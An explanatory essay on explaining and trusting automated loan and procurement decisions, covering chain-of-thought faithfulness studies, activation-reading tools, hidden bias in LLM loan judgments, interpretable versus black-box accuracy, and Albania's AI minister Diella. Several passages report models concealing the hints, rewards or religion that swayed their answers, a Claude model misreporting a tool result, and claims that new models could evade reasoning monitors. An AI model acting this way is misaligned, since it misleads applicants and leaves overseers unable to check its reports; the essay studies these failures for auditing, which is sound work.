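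In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured that answer and a statement that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. For each of these, another language model judged whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint.

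Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models weren't consistently better. Models acknowledged information from a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to use written reasoning to detect bias, since an auditor might not think to look for something as ordinary as pressure to be consistent.

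The exact percentages deserve little weight. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in Anthropic's test, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the figure for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. With only four answer options, some switches to the hinted answer may also have happened by chance, and in those cases there was no influence to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026) reduces that risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so it is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance.

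Young also searched for words connected with the hint in the models' reasoning and in the final answers that users would read. The words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Keyword matching is crude, but a gap this wide is unlikely to come from the method alone. If a bank sends an applicant only the final answer, the applicant gets the less informative text.

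Planted hints are artificial, and models can often answer the questions in these tests without much reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. A model might need it for a complicated loan file, though probably not for a simple one. But models also write unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work that found models answering "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, with an argument for each.

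The newest models may make the problem worse. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concludes that models of this class could, under adversarial conditions, evade the monitors that read their reasoning. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, which a bank has no reason to do. For loan decisions, the more relevant worry is that a model that can decide without writing out its reasoning has less need to write down what it based the decision on.

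### Reading a model's internal activity

The written reasons may be incomplete, so one could try to examine the calculation itself. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, which people cannot read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate them by training two copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into a few lines of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals. For three Claude models, about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations could be recovered from the descriptions.

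Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to examine a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a result. They gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The translated activations suggested it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate technique, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account. An auditor reading only the output would have assumed the number came from the tool.

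In another experiment, researchers asked the model for an odd number but revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. It answered 42 and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the translations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a translation, converted the edit back into numbers and added them to the model's activations. The model then chose odd numbers much more often. Hint tests can't provide this kind of evidence, which connects something inside the model to its choice.

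The translations are unreliable in their details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a translation might include a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than specific ones, and that claims which recurred over several words were right more often than isolated ones. They could measure this only for claims about the input text, because they could not look up what the model was "thinking".

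Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself. Rebuilding an activation requires only enough information to pick it out, much as a passport number picks out a person without describing them, so a false sentence could pass the test. They accept that the reward experiment shows a causal link to the choice, but note that the edited state might represent the instructions and not be a belief about being rewarded. For an auditor, this distinction may matter less than they suggest. If editing a state that represents an applicant's religion changed a loan decision, the bank would have a problem whether or not that state counted as a belief.

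The evidence is mixed on whether such tools improve on reading the model's text. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations by changing parts of a prompt and checking whether the explanations helped predict the effect on the answer. Interpretability tools gave no improvement for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a benefit in a different task, in which automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Auditors with access to the translations were better at discovering why the model misbehaved.

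Lindsey, who wrote the update for Anthropic's interpretability team, describes a shift from trying to understand neural networks completely towards safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving workable, and Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These methods also need access to a model's internal numbers, which a bank renting a model from a vendor often lacks.

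### A refusal written by a language model

The bank could replace its formula with a language model that reads each application and writes a judgment. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in roughly this role, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and also tested them in hiring and university admissions. A program proposed factors that might influence a decision, created two versions of each application that differed only in one factor, and looked for factors that changed decisions but that the models rarely gave as a reason.

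Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and it cited religion in neither decision. It described the same ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Across all the applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is modest and the model is no longer current, but it is still troubling that each decision, read alone, would look like a sensible weighing of debt against income.

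The same explanation can also accompany very different numbers. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate how reliable various people were, given details such as their race and profession. One model wrote that it did not adjust for those details and had no independent information about the person's honesty. This justification appeared with ratings from 0.5 to 1.0. If those ratings were repayment scores, the same justification could accompany a refusal or an approval at the bank's threshold of 0.60.

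Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tests stated reasons more directly. A model chose among several candidates, each with a short profile, and explained that it had ruled one out because its profile lacked some fact, such as a director's date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. Across three small open models, when only one of the two sentences moved the choice to the rejected candidate, it was the sentence with the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. So the stated reasons seem to have had some influence on the models' choices.

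That result didn't hold up in three other models. In a further run, Rastogi found that an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more when it was attached to the candidate the model had rejected than when it was attached to one the model had never mentioned, so part of the effect may have nothing to do with the stated reason. In a small pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. Larger models may well make fewer such mistakes, but a refused applicant who was told that a document was missing should check the file.

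A written judgment helps with this sort of checking because it can expose a wrong figure in the bank's records and gives a reason that a court can reject as irrelevant or unlawful. It is weaker evidence that the stated reason produced the decision, and weaker still that nothing else influenced it. If the stated reason for a refusal is debt, the bank could test it by removing the debt from the file and rerunning the model, several times if its answers vary. If the model still rejects the application, debt was not the deciding reason. An unstated influence such as religion is much harder to find, because an effect of 3.7 percentage points shows up only across many applications, and the applicant has only one application to examine.

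## Whether explainable systems perform worse

A bank can avoid much of the trouble with post-hoc explanations by making decisions with a model people can read, such as the two-feature loan formula. The usual objection is that readable models make more mistakes. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes lenders as choosing between logistic regression, which is easy to interpret but may predict less well, and large collections of decision trees, which have become popular because they predict better.

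### What the trade-off claims

The best interpretable model can't outperform the best model overall, because interpretable models are a subset of all models. The important question is whether any gap between them is large enough to matter in real decisions.

Researchers can't check every possible model, so they take the ones that particular algorithms find and compare them on cases held back from training. A simple model sometimes performs better than a flexible one, because the flexible model can learn chance patterns in the training data that don't recur.

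People also make the stronger claim that accuracy falls steadily as models become easier to understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticises a chart of this relationship from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The chart had no units on its axes and was not based on an experiment. *Research paper published in IJIM*, a summary from OVGU, the university in Magdeburg, also rejects a continuous trade-off and reports three groups of algorithms with somewhat different performance. It adds that a model can be mathematically interpretable even if its users can't understand it.

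### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is secret or too complicated to follow.

She begins with the weakness of the alternative, post-hoc explanation. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, the bank could use the explanation to make decisions and discard the black box. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and an applicant can't tell whether their case is an exception. This argument works against explanations that imitate a whole model, but less well against a counterfactual explanation, which can be exactly true of one refusal even though it leaves a great deal out.

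The more original part of the argument concerns how many good models there are. Breiman, a statistician, observed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. If L(f) is the error rate of model f, f* is the best model anyone has found, and ε is the extra error the analyst will tolerate, the set contains every model f for which

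L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Suppose a neural network gets 14.8% of the bank's past loans wrong, the loan formula gets 15.0% wrong, and a rule that approves anyone whose debt payments take less than 30% of their income gets 15.2% wrong. If the bank tolerates half a percentage point of extra error, all three belong to the Rashomon set, and the bank can choose the debt rule, which fits on one line of a letter. The three may give different decisions for some applicants, which could matter in an appeal.

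Rudin claims that a large Rashomon set probably contains an interpretable model, because simple functions can approximate complicated ones. A straight line, for example, can closely match a slightly wavy curve. If an analyst can change a good model a little in any direction without making it much worse, one of those changes is likely to lead to a simpler model that is nearly as good.

Breiman himself drew the opposite conclusion, writing that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the Rashomon effect, which Breiman named, undermines this claim wherever outcomes are noisy, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different results. For example, whether a borrower repays depends partly on illnesses and lay-offs that no application form records. A complicated model can't predict those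 either, and fitting it to them makes it less accurate on new cases. Analysts then have to use simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well. Rudin also thinks Breiman underrated simple models because he was thinking of straight-line formulas and the decision trees that a 1984 algorithm could find. Computers can now find much better small trees.

The argument shows that a good simple model is likely to exist if there is enough noise and simple functions can approximate the good complicated ones. It doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset. Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard, as Rudin acknowledges. Experiments are needed to determine how often the two conditions hold.

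### Three rules that matched COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest
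- otherwise, predict no arrest

An algorithm called CORELS produced the list from data. It looks for the list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty λ for every rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS took less than a minute to find a list for the Florida data that is provably the best by this measure.

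The list had about the same rates of correct predictions, false alarms and missed cases as COMPAS, the secret program in the Loomis case. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about a person, so the short list is easier to fill in correctly. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the COMPAS surveys will contain an error. For 130 independent entries, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. For the two entries in the loan formula, it is about 2%.

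This result is now several years old, and it is limited evidence that simple models can match complicated ones. Experts designed COMPAS without using machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The three rules therefore matched a model that was secret but not necessarily complicated. COMPAS was also a weak benchmark, since it predicted no better than untrained people in the study described earlier. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending no better than interpretable ones, and these are more relevant to whether explainable systems perform worse.

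The list shows one advantage of a readable model. Anyone can see that it predicts that an 18-year-old man with no criminal record will be arrested, and a court can reject the rule for that reason without commissioning a statistical study.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and one won a prize even though the organisers had not asked for interpretable models.

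### Tests on tabular data

Most of the later evidence concerns tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a feature, as in a loan book. The main interpretable competitor is the generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each feature, so a feature's effect can rise, flatten and fall. The loan formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is an additive model that can also include tables for pairs of features.

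*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, tuning each model, for 68,500 runs in total. It found no strict trade-off. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, though this advantage narrowed over time. Most of the networks were of a basic type, so the review doesn't test additive models against the best black boxes.

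*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared interpretable models with stronger alternatives, LightGBM and XGBoost, which are popular methods that combine many decision trees. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Over 24 real datasets, some about credit risk, LightGBM averaged 0.909, and the EBM and XGBoost both averaged 0.908. Three other, more compact interpretable methods scored between 0.898 and 0.900.

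The EBM's result supports Rudin, but the model's length weakens that support. Its tables had 2,278 entries on average, compared with 133 to 140 rules or terms in the compact models. Someone who needs only one applicant's score can look up a few entries, but an auditor checking the whole model has to read them all. Black boxes had almost no advantage over the EBM here, but using a model short enough to read in full lowered AUC by about one point.

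These tests also partly support Rudin's point about noise. Reoffending and credit-card default were among the hardest outcomes to predict in the collection, with AUC no higher than about 0.80. If even the best methods make many mistakes, the data probably contain few patterns that a complex model could capture and a simpler one would miss.

### Choosing among interpretable models

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, but only among interpretable methods. They used 216 real datasets to test nine methods for predicting a quantity and seven for predicting a category, with some methods in both groups. Their results show how hard it is to pick an interpretable model in advance, but can't show whether interpretability reduces accuracy, because they tested no black boxes.

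The methods ranked clearly at predicting quantities, with EBMs and a method that searches for short equations at the top. At predicting categories, which is what the bank needs to do, the EBM was slightly ahead, a crude method called naive Bayes was clearly behind, and the rest had no stable ranking. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how much the categories overlap, and mostly failed. A bank that gets disappointing results from one interpretable model and concludes that it needs a black box may just have picked the wrong interpretable model.

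Some interpretable models are also slow to train. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the ordinary method. Its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. Final training was still limited to five minutes on a single processor core for every method, which is trivial for a bank that retrains its model a few times a year. Analysts who know how to build such models are probably the larger expense.

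### A stronger black box

Since Rudin's original paper, researchers have developed tabular foundation models. These are neural networks that learn from many tables and can then make predictions from a new table of examples without further training. They set a higher standard for interpretable models.

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) tried to keep the accuracy of one such model, TabICLv2, while making the final calculation readable. Their method, TICL³, first fits a single linear formula to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, it then finds the 400 most similar past cases, fits a second linear formula to the first one's errors on those cases, and adds the two formulas together. The result is a sum of feature effects, like the loan formula, but its coefficients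 change from one applicant to the next.

Methods were compared on mean accuracy, the average share of test cases classified correctly. Over 386 evaluations drawn from four collections of datasets, TICL³ trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points. It beat CatBoost, a strong tree-based method, in 266 of the evaluations. Ordinary interpretable models did worse, with the EBM trailing TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, depending on the collection, and logistic regression by 5.9 to 10.8.

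These gaps are large enough to cast doubt on the claim in Rudin's 2025 paper that neural networks can't make progress on noisy problems. They don't refute it, because the averages combine results from noisy problems and others. Eisenberg and colleagues also capped the training data at 1,600 rows. A network already trained on other tables should have its biggest advantage when data are scarce, and a large bank has far more than 1,600 past loans.

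TICL³ is also less readable than it appears. The coefficients add up exactly to the score for a case, but there is no explanation of how the foundation model chooses the similar cases. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a coefficient of zero can therefore still affect the prediction. For example, an applicant's postal code could determine which past borrowers the bank compares them with and never appear in the explanation. Much of the accuracy depends on the choice of similar cases. On ten of the datasets, the shared formula alone was right 76.1% of the time, and adding the local correction raised this to 89.9%.

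*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) presents a different approach, in which each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A bank could show an applicant the past borrowers who were given the most weight, with their names removed. Miftachov and colleagues reported performance on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. Eisenberg and colleagues tested one version of the method and found that it scored 0.5 to 4.6 points below TabICLv2, a newer model than the one that version was built on. Billa and colleagues note that researchers who introduce a method can unintentionally bias the comparison in its favour. That caution applies to the results in both papers, including the 1.1-point figure.

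### Why the gap varies between datasets

Averages across datasets hide how much the difference in performance between explainable and other systems depends on the problem. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports macro F1 for individual datasets. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and macro F1 is its average over the categories.

| Dataset | Cases | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
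|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Customer churn | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |

On the German credit data, a formula like the bank's scores 0.015 lower than the black box. That difference could be chance, since scores in these experiments varied by up to 0.032 between splits of the data. On the forest cover data, where the task is to predict the type of trees on a plot of land, the same kind of formula is almost useless, while XGBoost is very good.

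The decision tree results suggest that much of logistic regression's loss in performance comes from fitting only straight lines. On the churn and car data, a tree recovers most of that loss. On the forest cover data, a large gap remains even with a tree that may be too big to read.

Explainable models can also perform worse when features interact. An additive model can't represent that a debt is more dangerous for someone on a low income unless it has a term for that pair of features. *BAM* (2026) found that additive models without such terms fell well behind on bicycle hire data, probably because the features interact strongly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states more generally that additive models lose performance when interactions among many features dominate.

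But flexible black boxes can miss interactions too. Krishnamoorthy built an artificial dataset in which two important pairs of features were hidden among 100 features. A compact, readable method designed to look for pairs reached an AUC of 0.960, against 0.881 for XGBoost, because it better suited the structure of the problem.

Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTab, does well on all four datasets in the table. It is a neural network that adds up learned features and uses short rules to describe them, although some features have no such rule. On forest cover it scored 0.878, ahead of the decision tree and behind XGBoost. However, an average prediction there involved 115 active features, compared with 19 on the German credit data. An explanation covering that many features would probably be too long for an applicant to read, even though the model counts as interpretable.

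### Images, text and language models

Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language. These problems have little noise (a picture of a chair always shows a chair), so her explanation for the success of simple models doesn't apply to them.

She has proposed interpretable networks for images nonetheless. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reported in 2018 that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. Users can see which comparisons produced the answer, but not why the network rated two patches of feathers as similar. TICL³'s choice of cases is unexplained in much the same way.

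The company Guide Labs has measured how much performance a language model loses when some interpretability is built in from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which passes its internal calculation through a layer of labelled concepts before choosing its words. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts for this layer. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In experiments at many smaller scales, the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, and the loss did not grow with the size of the model.

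This is encouraging, but it is hard to tell from the 10% how much performance is lost by making a model explainable. The figure combines the effects of the concept layer and of less training, and it comes from the company that makes the model. Part of each prediction also passes through an unlabeled channel, which carries whatever the concepts miss. The leading models are far more capable than an open model of this size.

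The figure also doesn't measure how much performance a language model would lose if it had to reason legibly, so that its written steps contain everything that determined the answer. Measuring that would require comparing the same model trained with and without the requirement. The loss could well grow as models improve. Anthropic reports that its newest model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and a legibility rule would have to forbid that or make up for it.

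A bank may be able to avoid the question by limiting what the language model does. Madsen and colleagues describe an older design, the concept bottleneck model, in which a network turns the input into concepts that people understand and a simple function then calculates the answer from them. Similarly, a language model could read an applicant's letters and bank statements and fill in the two figures that the loan formula needs. Nobody could fully explain how the model read the documents, but the applicant could check whether it had written down 800 euros or 900, and the formula would calculate the result from there by arithmetic.

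### The argument from medicine

Alex London's comparison of opaque systems to effective treatments that nobody could explain is strongest where the opaque systems are more accurate. If a readable system misses ten tumours in every hundred and an opaque one misses five, using the readable system means missing the tumours of five more patients.

The benchmarks suggest that on ordinary tabular data, opaque models are often no more accurate than readable ones, so choosing an opaque model would not help the extra five patients. In those cases, London's argument gives no reason to choose it.

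Another reply is that the evidence for a model is usually weaker than the evidence for a drug. Doctors trust an unexplained drug because trials showed that patients who took it did better, and the drug has the same composition in every hospital. A model's accuracy figure usually comes from old records, and its inputs change from place to place. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some of the images. The word identifies the type of x-ray machine and is not direct evidence about the patient's lungs. Such a network can score well on records from the hospital where it was trained and fail at a hospital that uses x-ray machines differently.

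Rudin concludes that people need to see inside the model. London could answer that this is an argument for better trials, since a trial at the second hospital would expose the failure without anyone reading the network's weights. That seems right, but it limits his argument to systems that have passed such a trial. Few lenders could show one, because a bank would have to lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally reject and see who repaid to find out whether its refusals are correct.

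### What a percentage point is worth

For many decisions, the choice is between a small gain in accuracy and a model that people can check. Suppose an opaque model and a readable one have error rates of 15.0% and 16.1%, the same 1.1-point gap as between TICL³ and its black box. Over 100,000 decisions, the opaque model makes 15,000 errors and the readable one makes 16,100.

The readable model ends up with fewer errors if being able to read it helps people correct over 1,100 more errors, or 6.8% of its 16,100, than users of the opaque model correct. If users of the opaque model correct 5% of its errors, or 750, users of the readable one have to correct more than 1,850, or about 11.5%.

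Whether 6.8% is realistic depends on who does the correcting. Applicants complain about wrongful refusals but not about loans they should never have received. If half of the errors are wrongful refusals, applicants would have to get 13.7% of those reversed to close the gap by themselves. Many of the easiest corrections don't count towards the total, because a wrong figure in the record, such as the 900 euros, can come to light whichever model the bank uses. Reviewers will also overturn some decisions that were right, and those new errors must be subtracted from the total.

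Corrections made before a model goes into use may matter more, because each one changes every later decision, including those nobody would have appealed. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because the team could interpret the models, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

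The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, although the bank's choice of a 0.60 threshold already treats some as worse than others. A lender should weight each kind of error by its cost before comparing the totals. The calculation also requires error rates for both models, and a lender that never fitted a readable model has only one. Rudin suggested two rules that would change this. The stricter would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were, so it would at least have to try some.

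## What incorruptibility means for a machine

A bank can choose a readable model, test it carefully and explain every refusal honestly, and still employ someone who sells approvals. Incorruptibility, as defined at the start, means that no one can gain privately from a decision by improperly influencing the system or the people around it. The gain may be money, a job, a vote or a favour for a friend.

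"Improper" is the hardest word in the definition to interpret. An applicant can influence the decision to their own advantage by paying off a debt to raise their score or by forging a payslip. Only the forgery is improper, because the rule is meant to encourage applicants to pay off debt.

Influence can be improper without breaking a rule. Some philosophers of public office hold that officials act corruptly when they use their power for a purpose it was not given for, even if no rule forbids it. Suppose a loan officer moves an applicant to the front of the queue because the applicant owes the officer money and will repay it out of the loan. The applicant qualifies, and the bank may have no rule about the order of the queue. On this view the officer still acts corruptly, because the bank did not give the officer control of the queue to collect private debts.

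No real system meets the definition perfectly. A decision is more or less incorruptible depending on how many people someone would have to bribe, deceive or threaten, and on how likely anyone is to notice.

### Accuracy, impartiality, consistency and security

Suppose a manager at the bank secretly owns part of a firm that makes expensive short-term loans to people banks refuse. The manager raises the approval threshold from 0.60 to 0.65, using their own password and the proper menu. The system is still secure, in the sense that nobody without permission has changed it. It is consistent, because the same figures always produce the same answer, and impartial, because it ignores who the applicants are. But the manager profits from the extra refusals, so the decisions are corrupt. The applicant in the loan case, who would score 0.62 with the correct debt figure, would now be refused even after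 the bank fixed its mistake.

High accuracy doesn't show that decisions are honest either. If a clerk sells 50 approvals in a year when the bank makes 100,000 decisions, the error rate rises by at most 0.05 percentage points. A model that is wrong 15% of the time makes 15,000 ordinary errors, so the 50 sold approvals would not be noticeable among them.

A system can be inaccurate, partial or inconsistent without being corrupt. A programmer who enters debts in the wrong unit makes the loan formula nearly useless but gains nothing by it. A model that marks people down for their neighbourhood is partial even if nobody paid for that result. A well-supervised lottery for loans would be very hard to corrupt, but it could not pick out the people likely to repay, and it could give two identical applicants different answers.

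### The argument that nobody can bribe a machine

The popular case for handing decisions to machines skips these distinctions. Nasha Niva's *In Albania, developers of the first virtual AI minister* gives the core of it in a phrase: AI "has no personal interests, relatives". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A decision is corrupt only if whoever makes it serves a private interest.
2. A program has no private interests.
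3. The program makes the decision.
4. Therefore the decision cannot be corrupt.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise has a problem.

The private interest behind a corrupt decision can belong to someone other than the decision-maker. When an honest official awards a contract on the strength of forged documents, the private interest is the forger's. *Bribing the Machine* (Nichols, 2019) bases its account of corruption on this possibility. It describes the threat of people deliberately distorting an algorithm so that its decisions benefit "self-interested third parties" instead of the public. Nichols expects them to try both during development and after the algorithm goes into use, and argues that existing safeguards can't protect it. Nichols proposes openness about how developers build such algorithms and what the algorithms contain, and penalties for people who corrupt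 them.

Transparency International's *Bribes for bias* defines "corrupt AI" more narrowly than Nichols does, as the abuse of AI systems for private gain by holders of public power. This definition would exclude a vendor who hides a preference for its own clients in a system it sells to a ministry. Nichols's definition includes the vendor, which seems right, since the ministry's decisions would be just as crooked.

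The premise that a program has no private interests is true of the loan formula, which can't spend money and has no relatives to favor. It is less certain for language models. In the odd-number experiment described earlier, the offer of a reward seems to have changed a Claude model's answer, even though the model had no use for the reward in the way an official has for cash. This was one artificial test, and bribing the model directly is probably not the main danger. Still, a bank that lets a language model read applicants' letters shouldn't assume that an offer in a letter has no effect.

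The weakest premise is that the program makes the decision. It usually makes only part of it, and people can corrupt the rest at several points:

- Whoever chooses the rule can tilt it, like the manager who raised the threshold or an official who writes a tender's technical requirements around one firm's product.
- Whoever supplies the data can change it. A clerk could record debt payments of 800 euros instead of 900 for a fee.
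- Whoever runs the system can skip it for certain files, or show one bidder the prices that others have offered.
- Whoever presents the case can lie in it, and bidders can agree in advance who will submit the lowest price.
- Whoever acts on the output can ignore it, or let the winner of a contract renegotiate the price a month later.

None of these requires the program to want anything. Some do not change its calculation, so even a mathematical proof that the program followed its rule would not reveal them.

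The argument does support the more modest conclusion that software can replace an official who demands money for something the citizen is already entitled to. Transparency International accepts that digital services leave officials with less discretion and therefore fewer opportunities for corruption. For a routine document with clear conditions, that may remove most of the problem. Large contracts are different because bidders can gain by bribing whoever chooses the conditions.

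### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government says it has put the argument into practice. Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens obtain state documents online. Anliker writes in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which reports directly to Prime Minister Edi Rama, developed it with Microsoft.

On 11 September 2025 Rama presented Diella as the cabinet member in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders (competitions for state contracts) "100 percent free from corruption". Sceptics noted at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight or safeguards against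 manipulation.

The title of minister has little legal substance. The German broadcaster DW points out that Albania's constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person. The presidential decree that approved the cabinet made Rama responsible for Diella. This identifies someone to blame, but it also puts the country's most powerful politician in charge of a system meant to keep politicians away from public contracts.

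The promise understandably appealed to people. Reuters' *The probe into corruption at the heart of Albania's government* (2026) reports that special prosecutors accuse Belinda Balluku, then deputy prime minister, of steering two construction tenders in 2021 worth more than 200 million euros. She denies wrongdoing. Kosova.Today's *SPAK dërgon në gjykatë dosjen ndaj ish-zv kryeministres Balluku* (2026) reports that the prosecutors sent a case against her and 27 other defendants to court in November 2026. They say she "predetermined the winner". If so, a program that scored the bids impartially might have made this harder, but she could still have arranged for requirements that only one bidder would meet.

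#### The investigation of the agency

In December 2025 the same prosecutors announced an investigation of AKSHI, and its director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), senior officials are accused of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

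Prosecutors also suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him so that he would withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Their statement, quoted in Tirana Times, alleges more broadly that the suspects used violence and intimidation to make competing companies drop complaints, including some that could have changed which bid came first. A program that scored bids impartially might have produced fairer rankings, but it could not have protected bidders from kidnappers, and a corrupt ranking stands if bidders are too afraid to appeal it.

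These are still allegations. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and the owners of two technology companies, but no one had been indicted. IntelliNews also reports that the suspect tenders did not cover Diella's development. Later that month, according to Tirana Times (2026), a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure was arrested after months on the wanted list. In November the former director was still under investigation. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that Albania's high court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the police twice a month and a ban on leaving the country.

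Stories that Diella itself took a bribe are fabricated. *How "Diella" Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation* (Karaj, 2026) traces them to a Croatian satirical article about a bribe of 14 bitcoins. A Russian propaganda network republished the article as news on 5 December 2025, and the speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament then repeated the story in a meeting with Vladimir Putin. The real investigation became public less than two weeks after the fake story, which made the two easy to confuse.

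#### What Diella does in procurement

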